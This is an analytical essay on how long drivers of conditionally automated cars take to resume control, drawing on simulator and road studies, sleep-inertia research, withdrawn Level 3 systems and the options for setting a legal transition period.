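People who had been using the automation took longer to look at the speedometer and side mirror than manual drivers who heard a warning at the same point. Kinnear and colleagues present this as an effect of fatigue, but the manual drivers were in the same tiring conditions, so the delay may come as much from having stopped driving as from being tired. The German insurers' earlier experiment also found late glances at the mirrors and speedometer, even though the researchers had not deliberately tired the participants.

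### Why some activities keep people alert

A non-driving activity can delay a takeover, but it can also keep the person awake. Writing a message or solving a puzzle requires continual decisions and responses, which raise arousal, the general level of alertness in the brain and body. Sitting in a quiet car on an empty road requires almost none. The smaller increase in drowsiness in heavier traffic fits this explanation.

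Weinbeer and colleagues (2018) tested whether activities limit drowsiness by letting people relax in an automated car, then giving them a dictation task, another activity or more relaxation. Nobody in the dictation or activity groups reported more than a high level of drowsiness after the transition demand. This support is modest because a high level of drowsiness is still a concern. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021), in *General Safety Regulation*, a report for the European Commission, also concluded that activities may delay passive fatigue or reduce its effects.

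A regulator who banned every absorbing activity could therefore leave users less distracted but sleepier. The best activities would probably keep people mentally busy while leaving their eyes and hands free. Conversation does this, and Road Safety Knowledge Centre reports that the passengers in the Nottingham follow-up could help keep drivers awake but could also distract them.

Huysamen and colleagues point out that a camera needs to see a person's eyes to monitor drowsiness continuously. Activities that take people's eyes off the road make this harder, so the car will be less able to confirm that somebody looking down at a magazine is awake.

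### How people drive after waking up

Some users-in-charge may fall asleep despite a ban, and researchers are also preparing for Level 4 cars in which people could be free to nap. The main problem is sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that can last up to 30 minutes after waking.

In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used brain recordings to confirm that 31 people in a simulator were asleep, then woke them and had them take over the driving. Fifteen seconds after waking, the participants made more driving errors than when they were alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly. They drove more slowly than usual, but their speed was unsteady for at least ten minutes.

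According to *Resync* (2021), Wörle's team had earlier concluded that 60 seconds should be enough for a takeover after sleep, although drivers reacted about three seconds more slowly than usual. The two results are compatible if a minute is enough time to sit up and take control but not to recover fully.

*Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 44 people. Some took over one, seven or 15 minutes after waking, while a control group had not slept. Lane keeping, braking time and mental workload did not differ significantly. Takeovers after one minute were successful but hectic, and a 15-minute wait made some people tired again. The researchers recommended allowing one to seven minutes after waking.

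The experiment had only about 11 people in each group, so it could have missed small or moderate effects. Its participants were also well rested and took short afternoon naps, whereas Wörle's had slept only about four hours the night before. Wörle's study is probably more relevant to people who fall asleep by accident, because many of them will be short of sleep.

Without a deadline, people take much longer than ten seconds to resume control. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, let nine people choose when to take over. Over 33 test drives, the average takeover time after a nap was 1.5 minutes and the longest was about 3.5 minutes. Because nobody hurried the participants, these times do not show how soon they could have driven safely.

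Later work at the same German research institute, Fraunhofer IOSB, distinguishes between sleeping and resting with closed eyes. heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car* (2026) reports that a resting person was ready after about ten seconds, while a sleeping person needed at least two minutes. The Star's *Are you nodding off?* (2026), describing the same project, says sleep inertia lasts at most two minutes. Wörle and colleagues' results fit the two-minute minimum better, since their drivers had trouble keeping to their lane for three minutes.

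Current cars cannot reliably detect whether someone is resting or asleep. Fraunhofer researchers are training an AI system to do so from posture and small movements, and are checking its output against brain recordings.

### Deep sleep and short naps

Airlines already let pilots nap under certain conditions. One approach, the NASA nap, limits the nap to 40 minutes so that the pilot does not fall into deep sleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested whether a time limit would also work for drivers. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. When the nap ended, the car raised the reclined seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over.

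Takeover times increased with the length of the nap. Driving errors did not, but they increased when people woke from stable or deep sleep. A timer alone could not make naps safe, because a tired person may already be sleeping deeply when a short nap ends.

Tomzig's team report in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) that people who woke from deeper sleep still had sleepy patterns of brain activity, even though their heart rates rose. The team suspected that the stress of having to act immediately caused the rise. A system that judged readiness from heart rate alone might wrongly classify these people as alert. The researchers advise against waking people from deeper sleep and, if it is unavoidable, recommend giving them time to recover before they take over.

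A nap may still be better than driving while sleepy. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues found that after a nap people slowed down to compensate and their lane keeping soon recovered, while sleepy drivers did neither. In *Sleep in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024) found less recovery after a nap. Driving stayed at a fairly constant low level, but sleepy drivers got steadily worse the longer they drove.

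In a survey of 280 people, *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026), about 42% said they would sleep in a self-driving car if they could. Those who wanted the car to wake them before the automated stretch ended asked for 7.7 minutes' notice on average, which is about nine miles at 70 mph. A car could give that much notice before a planned handover, but not when it detects roadworks a few hundred metres ahead.

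If a car allows only ten seconds to take over, a different risk is that a user who has dozed off may wake at the transition demand and grab the wheel while still unfit to drive, because their legal immunity is about to end. Letting the car stop itself would probably be safer if it can reach a hard shoulder, but if it can only stop in a live lane, both stopping and taking over are dangerous.

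## Studies on real roads and experience with cars on sale

Almost all the evidence on takeovers, including those after sleep, comes from simulators. Martens and Zhang note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that, of the 129 studies Zhang and colleagues pooled, only three took place on roads and two on test tracks. Since then, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have supplied cars that let the driver look away from the road, but the companies do not seem to have published any figures on how ordinary people respond to real transition demands.

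### The VENTURER trials at 20 mph

VENTURER was a government-funded driverless car project in Bristol. Its first trial tested 50 people in a simulator, a self-driving vehicle or both, according to Robohub's *VENTURER driverless car project publishes results of first trials* (2017). The vehicle, a converted Bowler Wildcat, drove at 20 mph on campus roads at the University of the West of England. The simulator ran at 20, 30, 40 and 50 mph.

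The researchers called the handovers "planned" because participants knew that an alert could come at any moment. The word has a stricter meaning in UN Regulation 157.

People took the controls within two to three seconds, but needed much longer to drive normally again. Most measures of their driving settled after 20 to 30 seconds, although people stayed below the recommended speed for up to 55 seconds. At 50 mph in the simulator, most measures had not settled by 55 seconds, when the researchers stopped measuring.

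Graham Parkhurst, one of the researchers, concluded that automated cars should slow to somewhat less than 50 mph before handing over control. The evidence for that limit comes only from the simulator. Driving slowly after a takeover may also be sensible caution. A car that dropped below 50 mph in free-flowing motorway traffic would create a new hazard for the vehicles behind.

*Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) explains that the project tested town speeds because earlier researchers had mostly studied long motorway drives, often with a single handover near the end. In the simulator part of the trial, 31 drivers took over in about two seconds at 30 to 50 mph but were significantly slower at 20 mph (Morgan, Alford and colleagues, *Manual takeover and handover of a simulated fully autonomous vehicle*, 2017). They may have felt less hurried at 20 mph.

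The VENTURER team found no major differences between the simulator and the Wildcat, and took this as support for using simulators. But the Wildcat never went faster than 20 mph, so the trial cannot show whether simulators are accurate at motorway speeds, where people have much more reason to fear a real crash.

### Twelve Tesla drivers on the M40 and M42

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, tested takeovers on public motorways. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S in Warwickshire, where the limit was 70 mph, while the car's Autopilot steered and controlled the speed. An iPad next to the instrument panel displayed requests to take over, and a voice said "please resume control". An experimenter in the back seat managed the requests, and a safety driver in the passenger seat could prompt the participant or press an emergency stop button.

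Each drive lasted about 20 minutes, with a request every 30 to 45 seconds. Half the requests were to switch the automation on, so each person took back control about 12 times. The researchers compared these drivers with 26 people in a simulator, apparently the same group as in Eriksson and Stanton's earlier experiment on routine handovers.

| Takeover time | Motorway | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.08 s | 4.56 s |
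| Range covered by the middle half of times | 1.16 s | 1.63 s |
| Fastest | 1.21 s | 1.97 s |
| Slowest | 15.41 s | 25.75 s |

Drivers typically resumed control about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway than in the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues thought this was mainly because the risk was real, since earlier studies of other tasks in cars had found similar differences. But the Tesla drivers could end the automation by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also used driver assistance before, and had taken extra training to satisfy the insurance requirements.

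Eriksson and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 between the road and simulator times, and concluded that simulators are a valid way to compare conditions. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists always rise together. It shows that the two sets had a similar shape, with most times close together and a few very long ones, but not that an activity which slows people down in a simulator also slows them down on the road.

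Slow takeovers have now been recorded on a real motorway, which makes them harder to dismiss. If an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) had started braking from 70 mph after ten seconds, at 4 metres per second squared, the car would have slowed to about 22 mph by the time the slowest Tesla driver took over. But that driver had no deadline, and the researchers had told everyone to respond only when it felt safe, so the driver could reasonably have waited for a lorry to pass, for example.

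The researchers argued that designers should plan for everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as they do when fitting equipment to people's bodies. But if a transition period were too short for the slowest 5% of takeovers, the car would start to stop itself after one in every twenty demands.

### Where the Department for Transport's three seconds comes from

The Department for Transport's 2025 report gives an average takeover time of about 3 seconds on real roads and cites "Eriksson and Stanton (2017)". Its reference list contains two papers by Eriksson and Stanton, but not the paper on Tesla drivers. One of the two covers the earlier experiment on routine handovers, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) confirms took place in a simulator. The figure almost certainly comes from the Tesla paper, which reported a median of 3.08 seconds.

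The department cites the wrong reference for the 3-second figure, but its use of the figure is a bigger problem. It treats 3 seconds as the lower end of its range for taking over with sufficient awareness. The figure is how long attentive Tesla drivers with extra training took to respond to a request they knew would come within 45 seconds. These drivers were responsible for the car throughout and had to keep watching the road, and nobody measured how well they understood the traffic when they took over.

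Magazine readers start with much less information, and in the real-road tests that Jarosch and colleagues summarised they took 5 seconds.

### Why road studies are small and mostly routine

Road experiments put participants and other road users at risk, so researchers need precautions that make large samples expensive. The Tesla experiment had twelve participants and needed a safety driver, an experimenter and extra driver training. Because researchers cannot ethically stage an emergency on a public motorway, they mostly test routine handovers.

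Participants cannot safely stop watching the road in a car that needs supervision. One solution is a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person does some or all of the driving while the participant believes the car is automated. The participant can then read or play a game while a trained driver watches the traffic. Eriksson presented this method in slides for L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, and recommended moving tests out of the simulator where possible.

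A hidden driver makes the experiment safer and the participant's distraction more realistic, but researchers still cannot observe the full consequences of a missed demand. If the participant does not respond, the hidden driver has to handle the situation, and will probably do so better than an automated system that has reached its limits.

### Cars that let the driver look away

Owners of self-driving cars could provide much larger samples, on ordinary journeys with no experimenter present. Honda became the first company to offer such a car to customers in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan. Their system worked on congested motorways at up to about 50 km/h. Honda no longer makes the Legend.

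Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot system on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It eventually worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, but Mercedes told Carscoops that the limit in the United States was still 60 km/h. Fortune (2024) reported that American drivers could use it only in California and Nevada, on certain freeways, in daylight and in heavy traffic. According to EVMagz, the system also needed good weather and a vehicle to follow.

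BMW Group (2023) announced a similar option for the 7 Series in Germany, Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. It did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. The option cost €6,000, as electrive reported in *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

EVMagz reports that Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to resume control, the minimum under UN Regulation 157. The regulation covers both German systems, so the BMW also had to allow at least ten seconds, and both cars had to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver did not respond.

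These limits probably made transition demands common. A rain shower or a gap in traffic could end a session, and S&P Global (2026) lists regular deactivation among the reasons customers were disappointed. Many of the demands would have resembled the low-speed congestion scenario in the British simulator study, so the cars would have produced much less evidence about takeovers at 70 mph.

In February 2026, the 7 Series, S-Class and EQS were the only cars on sale in Germany with such a system, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series facelift that spring. S&P Global reported that Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand was too low to make it profitable, but that BMW would return to the idea if it found a viable business model.

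Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, and S&P Global expected the updated EQS to lose it too. A Mercedes spokesperson said the system did not offer customers much benefit and that a better one would arrive in two or three years, InsideEVs reported. Mercedes is aiming for a top speed of 81 mph, according to WardsAuto.

Meanwhile, both companies are selling driver assistance. Ashby reported in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (2026) that Mercedes planned to launch hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany at the end of 2026, but the driver must always be ready to take over. By late 2026, none of the three companies appeared to offer a new car that let the driver stop watching the road. Owners of older cars may still be able to use the feature, although BMW's depends on connected services that are valid for two years.

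Both German companies gave mainly commercial reasons for withdrawing, but this does not show that their handovers were safe.

### The missing figures on failed takeovers

None of the three companies appears to have published how often drivers missed a transition demand, how many cars stopped in lane as a result, or how many collisions followed a takeover. The German companies probably have some of this information, because UN Regulation 157 requires an ALKS car to record its transition demands and minimum risk manoeuvres.

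An absence of reported crashes is weak evidence of safety unless we know how often people used the systems. Mercedes would not confirm its American sales figures to Fortune in April 2024, and according to California's records, it had sold only one equipped car in the state. One car could go years without a crash even if its handovers were fairly dangerous.

By a simple statistical rule, if drivers respond to all *n* demands in a study, the proportion they would miss could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A company would therefore need about 3,000 successful takeovers in a row to show that drivers miss fewer than one demand in 1,000. The Tesla experiment included only about 144 takeovers, so even a perfect record would have been compatible with drivers missing 2% of demands.

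The rule also assumes that takeovers are independent of each other, so three thousand takeovers by ten careful owners would be weak evidence about other drivers.

This matters in Britain because the Law Commissions expected developers to disclose in their safety cases how likely users were to miss a demand. Suppose 10,000 cars each issue two demands a day. If people miss one in 1,000, 20 cars a day will have to stop themselves, compared with about one car every five days if they miss one in 100,000. A regulator might accept stops in a live lane at the lower rate but not at the higher one, and the published evidence does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

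Simulator experiments are a poor substitute for evidence from real roads because their results often leave out people who fail to respond. A regulator could ask Mercedes and BMW for their records, but these would mostly cover slow traffic in good weather. The companies' customers had also paid thousands of euros for the feature, and may have known more about it than someone who borrows or hires a car.

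### Why test drivers and driver assistance cannot fill the gap

Companies have published more about their test vehicles. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported 272 automation failures on public roads, to which its professional test drivers responded in an average of 0.84 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

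Liang and colleagues compare this with the average of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, and conclude that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But test drivers watch the road as their job and expect the system to fail, while many of the simulator participants were looking at a screen, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from using a real car.

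Test drivers are an even worse guide to missed transition demands, because companies select and train them to intervene, sometimes before the system has issued a demand. When a test driver prevents a crash in under a second, it shows that the safety procedure worked, but it is very little evidence of whether a commuter who has been watching a film for 40 minutes would notice the alert.

Many ordinary drivers use driver-assistance systems, but they are supposed to supervise the car and step in without waiting for a demand. If a driver sees roadworks ahead and brakes, there is no alert from which to measure a takeover time. Many of the alerts that do occur are warnings to drivers who have stopped paying attention.

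People might miss a larger or smaller share of transition demands than of those warnings. A self-driving feature would let careful drivers look away too, so many more people would be absorbed in something else when the alert came. But people who ignore the road while using driver assistance may be unusually careless, and an ALKS normally gives at least ten seconds' notice while it continues to drive. Records from driver-assistance systems cannot show which effect would be larger.

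## Why no single takeover time is accepted, and how a period could still be set

Researchers would probably not agree on one takeover time even if Mercedes and BMW published every transition demand their cars had recorded. The records would show how often drivers respond late, but researchers and regulators would still have to decide which moment counts as taking over and how many late responses to accept.

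### One takeover, four answers

A driver who is playing a game on a phone when the car issues a transition demand might look up at the road after 0.8 seconds, have a hand on the wheel after 2, start to steer after 3, and first look in a side mirror after 8. The takeover time depends on which of these actions counts as the end of the takeover.

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counted the measures used in 71 papers on Level 3 automation. Four of these measures give very different results for the imagined driver.

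| Event that stops the clock | Time for the imagined driver | Papers that used it |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.8 s | 6 |
| Hand on the wheel or foot on the pedal | 2.0 s | 14 |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 3.2 s | 25 |
| First look in a side mirror | 8.0 s | 3 |

Another 30 papers timed how long people took to switch the automation off, which they could do by pressing a button before steering or by steering.

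Researchers also disagree about how much steering counts as deliberate. The 3.2 seconds in the third row of the table is based on the most common threshold, 2 degrees of wheel movement, and a driver who turns the wheel at 10 degrees a second. Cao and colleagues found thresholds from a quarter of a degree to 10 degrees, which would put this driver's takeover time between just over 3 seconds and 4 seconds. For the brake, the thresholds ranged from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel.

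The International Organization for Standardization defined takeover time in 2020 as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. But according to Liang and colleagues' review, researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some take it to be the first sign that the driver is physically ready, and others the first conscious use of the controls.

If every study used the same end point, the results would be much easier to compare, but a regulator would still have to decide whether that end point was the right one. The Department for Transport's simulator study also timed how long participants took to reach a suitable speed for the road, and 16.6% of those at UCL and 10.4% at Loughborough had not done so within 30 seconds. A driver can take over promptly by every measure in the table and still not reach a suitable speed in that time.

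### Differences that better measurement would not remove

The time needed also varies with the driver, the road conditions and what the driver was doing beforehand. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation added only about 0.2 seconds in light traffic, and older drivers were no slower. But in a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which everyone had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Both results could be right, since age may matter more when people have to stop reading than when they have to stop talking, or the two groups of older drivers may have differed.

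How long drivers take to resume control also depends on how long they are given. A regulator therefore cannot first measure the time drivers need and then set the period, because any measurement already gives participants a period, even if the researchers never mention it to them.

The recommended time also depends on what it is supposed to achieve, which is partly why the time budgets that researchers recommend in Liang and colleagues' main comparison range from 5 to 15 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 acceptable, because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people how they felt about the takeover and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15, which doesn't contradict Wan and Wu's result.

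### From an average to a share of late drivers

A regulator who had settled all of this would still need to know how many drivers would take longer than a given period to resume control. The Department for Transport's study does not report how many takeovers lasted more than ten seconds, but its means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate.

The estimate needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Takeover times cannot fall below zero, and a few slow people produce a long tail on the right. A lognormal distribution has that shape. It means that the logarithms of the times follow the ordinary bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that can be worked out from the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of the times themselves:

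σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

For people using a handheld phone at Loughborough, *m* was 5.25 seconds and *s* was 3.51.

1. *s*²/*m*² is 0.447, so σ² = ln 1.447 = 0.369, and σ = 0.608.
2. μ = ln 5.25 − 0.369/2 = 1.473. The median is e to the power 1.473, or about 4.4 seconds.
3. The logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.473)/0.608 = 1.36 standard deviations above μ. About 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 9% of takeovers would last longer than ten seconds.
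4. On a bell curve, 99% of values lie below 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. Here that point is e to the power (1.473 + 2.326 × 0.608), or about 18 seconds.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Site and activity | Mean | Standard deviation | Median, fitted | Median, observed | Over 10 seconds, fitted | 99% have taken over by, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughborough, handheld phone | 5.25 s | 3.51 s | 4.4 s | 4.39 s | 9% | 18 s |
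| UCL, handheld phone | 4.58 s | 3.18 s | 3.8 s | 3.74 s | 6% | 16 s |
| Loughborough, nothing, in congestion | 3.24 s | 1.55 s | 2.9 s | 3.17 s | 0.3% | 8 s |
| UCL, nothing, in congestion | 3.08 s | 2.70 s | 2.3 s | 2.44 s | 2.6% | 13 s |

At Loughborough, using a phone added two seconds to the average takeover time but made late takeovers about 25 times as common. That ratio depends heavily on how many drivers are slow without a phone. At UCL, a few were slow even with nothing to do, so phone use only slightly more than doubled late takeovers. It would be safer to conclude that a small difference in the average can hide a large difference in how often drivers take over late than to quote either ratio.

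The fitted medians are close to the observed ones, especially for the phone, which suggests that the fit is reasonable in the middle of the distribution but doesn't test the tail. An ordinary bell curve fitted to Loughborough's phone figures also puts about 9% of takeovers beyond ten seconds, but it has 99% of people finished by 13 seconds instead of 18. The bell curve is clearly the wrong shape, since it implies that 7% of people took over before the alert. Still, the comparison suggests that the 9% estimate depends less on the choice of curve than the 18-second estimate does.

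There are other reasons not to rely on these numbers. Participants had 30 seconds and no reason to hurry, so some of those who were late could probably have responded sooner. The data for many activities have two or three peaks, but a lognormal curve has only one. Perhaps some people grabbed the wheel at once while others put the phone away first, in which case a single curve blends two kinds of behaviour. Loughborough also had only 24 participants, so 9% of them is about two people.

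The Department for Transport also noticed that the long times tended to come from the same participants, whatever they had been doing. If late takeovers come from a small group rather than happening at random, a few drivers would face possible prosecution again and again, and most would hardly ever miss the deadline instead of missing it now and then.

Suppose a regulator accepted Loughborough's fitted curve anyway. The right period would then depend entirely on how many late takeovers were tolerable:

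| Acceptable share of late takeovers | Period needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.5 s |
| 1 in 20 | 12 s |
| 1 in 100 | 18 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 s |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because a sample of 24 people is too small to show what one person in a thousand would do. But even if two people agreed about every measurement in the study, one could think ten seconds is plenty and the other could want half a minute, only because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

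The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not settle the choice between them. According to the wording quoted in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, "anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge" must be able to perceive the demand, but the period need only be long enough for "the user-in-charge" to take control. The difference in wording may be accidental. If it is deliberate, Parliament wanted everyone to notice the demand but left the Secretary of State to decide how slow a response the period must allow for.

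### Why not simply allow longer?

A longer period of 18 or 30 seconds would give more slow drivers enough time to resume control. It may well be the right choice for a planned event, such as a motorway exit.

With a longer transition period, the system has to recognise earlier that it cannot handle an unplanned event. At 70 mph, eight more seconds means recognising roadworks or fog from 250 metres further away. A car that detects roadworks only 250 metres ahead could brake gently and stop in just under 16 seconds, so it would be stationary in its lane before an 18-second period ended.

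A system could try to avoid this by issuing demands on weaker evidence, but more of them would then be unnecessary. Drivers who have to stop reading several times a week for unnecessary demands might reasonably start to ignore the alert. A long period adds to this risk because drivers can't yet see a reason for the demand on the road.

People may also stay with their activity for part of the extra time. In an experiment on two-stage warnings, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred a seven-second gap between the warnings, and that a nine-second gap led them to pay more attention to what they had been doing. Extra time can still be useful, since drivers seem to act with most of it left. But a regulator could not assume that an 18-second period would produce the 1% of late takeovers in the example, because the 18-second figure comes from people who thought they had no deadline.

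### Making a late takeover less dangerous

The alternative is to accept that some people will respond late and make the consequences less serious. A person who misses a ten-second deadline can still take over while the car slows down.

On Loughborough's phone figures, about 9% of drivers would not have taken over after ten seconds. If the car then braked from 70 mph at 4 metres per second squared, it would stop nearly 18 seconds after the demand. Only about 1% of drivers would not have taken over by then. The other 8% would have done so while the car was still moving, though more slowly than the traffic. At 2 metres per second squared, the car would stop nearly 26 seconds after the demand, when only about 0.2% would not have taken over. Gentler braking would therefore prevent most of the complete stops without changing the legal deadline.

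But it needs about 245 metres to stop instead of 122. A car moving very slowly on a motorway also endangers the traffic behind it, even with its hazard lights on.

Where the car stops may matter even more. One car might give the driver ten seconds and be able to reach a refuge, while another gives 18 seconds but can only stop in its lane. If the first car stopped for every late driver, it would stop nine times as often as the second. It would still be the safer design if stopping in a live lane were more than nine times as dangerous as pulling into a refuge. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison properly, but engineers could answer the question without finding out how long people "really" need.

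The Law Commissions pointed out that existing motorway equipment reduces the danger of stopping in lane by detecting stationary vehicles, closing lanes and warning other drivers. A regulator might also accept a shorter period on roads with this equipment.

A better manoeuvre would also make the scheme fairer, because fewer slow drivers would face a charge over where their car stopped. It would not help a driver who, in a panic to beat the deadline, grabs the wheel at 9.9 seconds.

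### A fixed number, or one for each kind of road or activity

A fixed minimum, such as ten seconds, is the easiest rule to write, test and teach. But the same period has to suit both an alert driver on a quiet road and one absorbed in another activity in heavy traffic. Manufacturers may also give drivers only the minimum, as Mercedes did.

A minimum for each type of road would deal with some of that variation, and the Law Commissions were open to the idea. Cars already need to identify the type of road they are on, and drivers would find such a rule fairly easy to remember. Liang and colleagues describe a 2022 study that gives the idea some support. In it, Tanshi and Söffker found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

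However, conditions on one road can differ as much as conditions on two types of road. The roadworks and the congestion in the Department for Transport's study could occur on the same motorway an hour apart. Takeover times in the two differed by less than half a second, which was statistically significant but far smaller than the differences between people. A separate takeover period for each road type would probably be most useful for streets with pedestrians and junctions, where drivers have more to understand and researchers have tested takeovers least.

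Bryan Reimer's suggestion of tying the period to permitted activities is appealing because a company could let drivers watch films if it gave them more time to resume control. The company could also blank the car's screen when it issued the demand, which might justify a shorter period for watching a film than for reading a book.

However, a permitted activity can delay drivers as much as a banned one. The lognormal method puts about 6% of UCL's magazine readers (mean 4.33 seconds, standard deviation 3.39) beyond ten seconds, the same as for phone users. At Loughborough, the figure was about 5% for magazines and 9% for phones. If the rules allow magazines, banning phones does not justify a much shorter period.

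The car also cannot easily tell what someone is reading or how absorbed they are. The period would therefore always have to be long enough for the most absorbing permitted activity. In practice, that makes it a fixed minimum for each feature, though a better justified one.

### A period that adapts to the driver and the traffic

A more ambitious approach is an adaptive time budget, which adds a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to work out how large the buffer should be.

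Fifty-seven people, aged 18 to 72, used a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until it was seven seconds from a crash in its lane. It then beeped three times, and the driver had to take over, pass the crash and move back into the lane. Each person did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three mental loads. To create the mental load, drivers watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when its position matched a target, its last position or the one before that, depending on the load. After each takeover, they used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, from ten seconds less to ten seconds more.

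No drivers crashed, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and wanted more time. A heavier mental load made them more worried and less satisfied and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they asked for. This is a problem for setting the period by asking drivers, because they did not always want more time when they were less safe.

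Slower drivers wanted longer overall. When the researchers grouped the takeovers by how long they took, a straight line fitted the groups well:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took over in two seconds would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who took five seconds would want 10.4. Drivers therefore wanted a fairly steady margin of five or six seconds after taking control. From this, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

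Under the rule, a driver who the car predicts will take 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. A regulator would have trouble explaining why the slower driver should get less time. A smooth formula, such as the straight line, would avoid this.

The experiment also provides only limited evidence that adapting helps, because every driver had the same budget of seven seconds. Drivers performed best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control, but these were the drivers who had taken over in one or two seconds. They may have driven better because they were quick, alert or skilful, so the experiment cannot show that a slow driver would do as well if the car gave them longer.

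The adaptive rule matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. But most people had found seven seconds too short, and the researchers took the two margins from the same people's answers. A fixed nine seconds might have done about as well. No participant experienced a budget that adapted, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed it or driven better with it.

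### Knowing when responsibility returns

An adaptive period raises a legal problem that a driving simulator cannot solve. Responsibility returns to the user-in-charge when the period ends, so they need to know roughly when that will be. People can learn roughly how long a fixed ten seconds lasts. But if the car allows 8 seconds one day and 14 the next because the traffic is heavier or the driver looks tired, past experience is little help in judging the deadline.

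A countdown display could distract a driver who has just looked up from a book and should be watching the road. It also would not correct a wrong prediction of how long the driver needs. If the car wrongly judged a driver to be alert and allowed eight seconds instead of twelve, that driver would become criminally responsible four seconds sooner because of a software mistake.

Liang and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty in their review. They expect disputes about whether an accident was the fault of the driver or of a badly calibrated time budget, and want standard ways of interpreting the car's data. They also recommend presenting time budgets to drivers as uncertain estimates. This reflects the uncertainty of the prediction, but it cannot work for a legal deadline, because a person needs to know exactly when they become liable to prosecution.

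One compromise would be for the car to give an early notice with no legal effect, timed to suit the driver and the traffic, and then a formal transition demand of fixed length. A slow or absorbed driver would get more notice, but the legal period would stay the same. The notice might tempt some people to carry on with what they were doing until the formal demand, as the nine-second gap did in the two-stage experiment. It also wouldn't help with sudden events, such as a load falling off the lorry in front, because the car couldn't foresee them.
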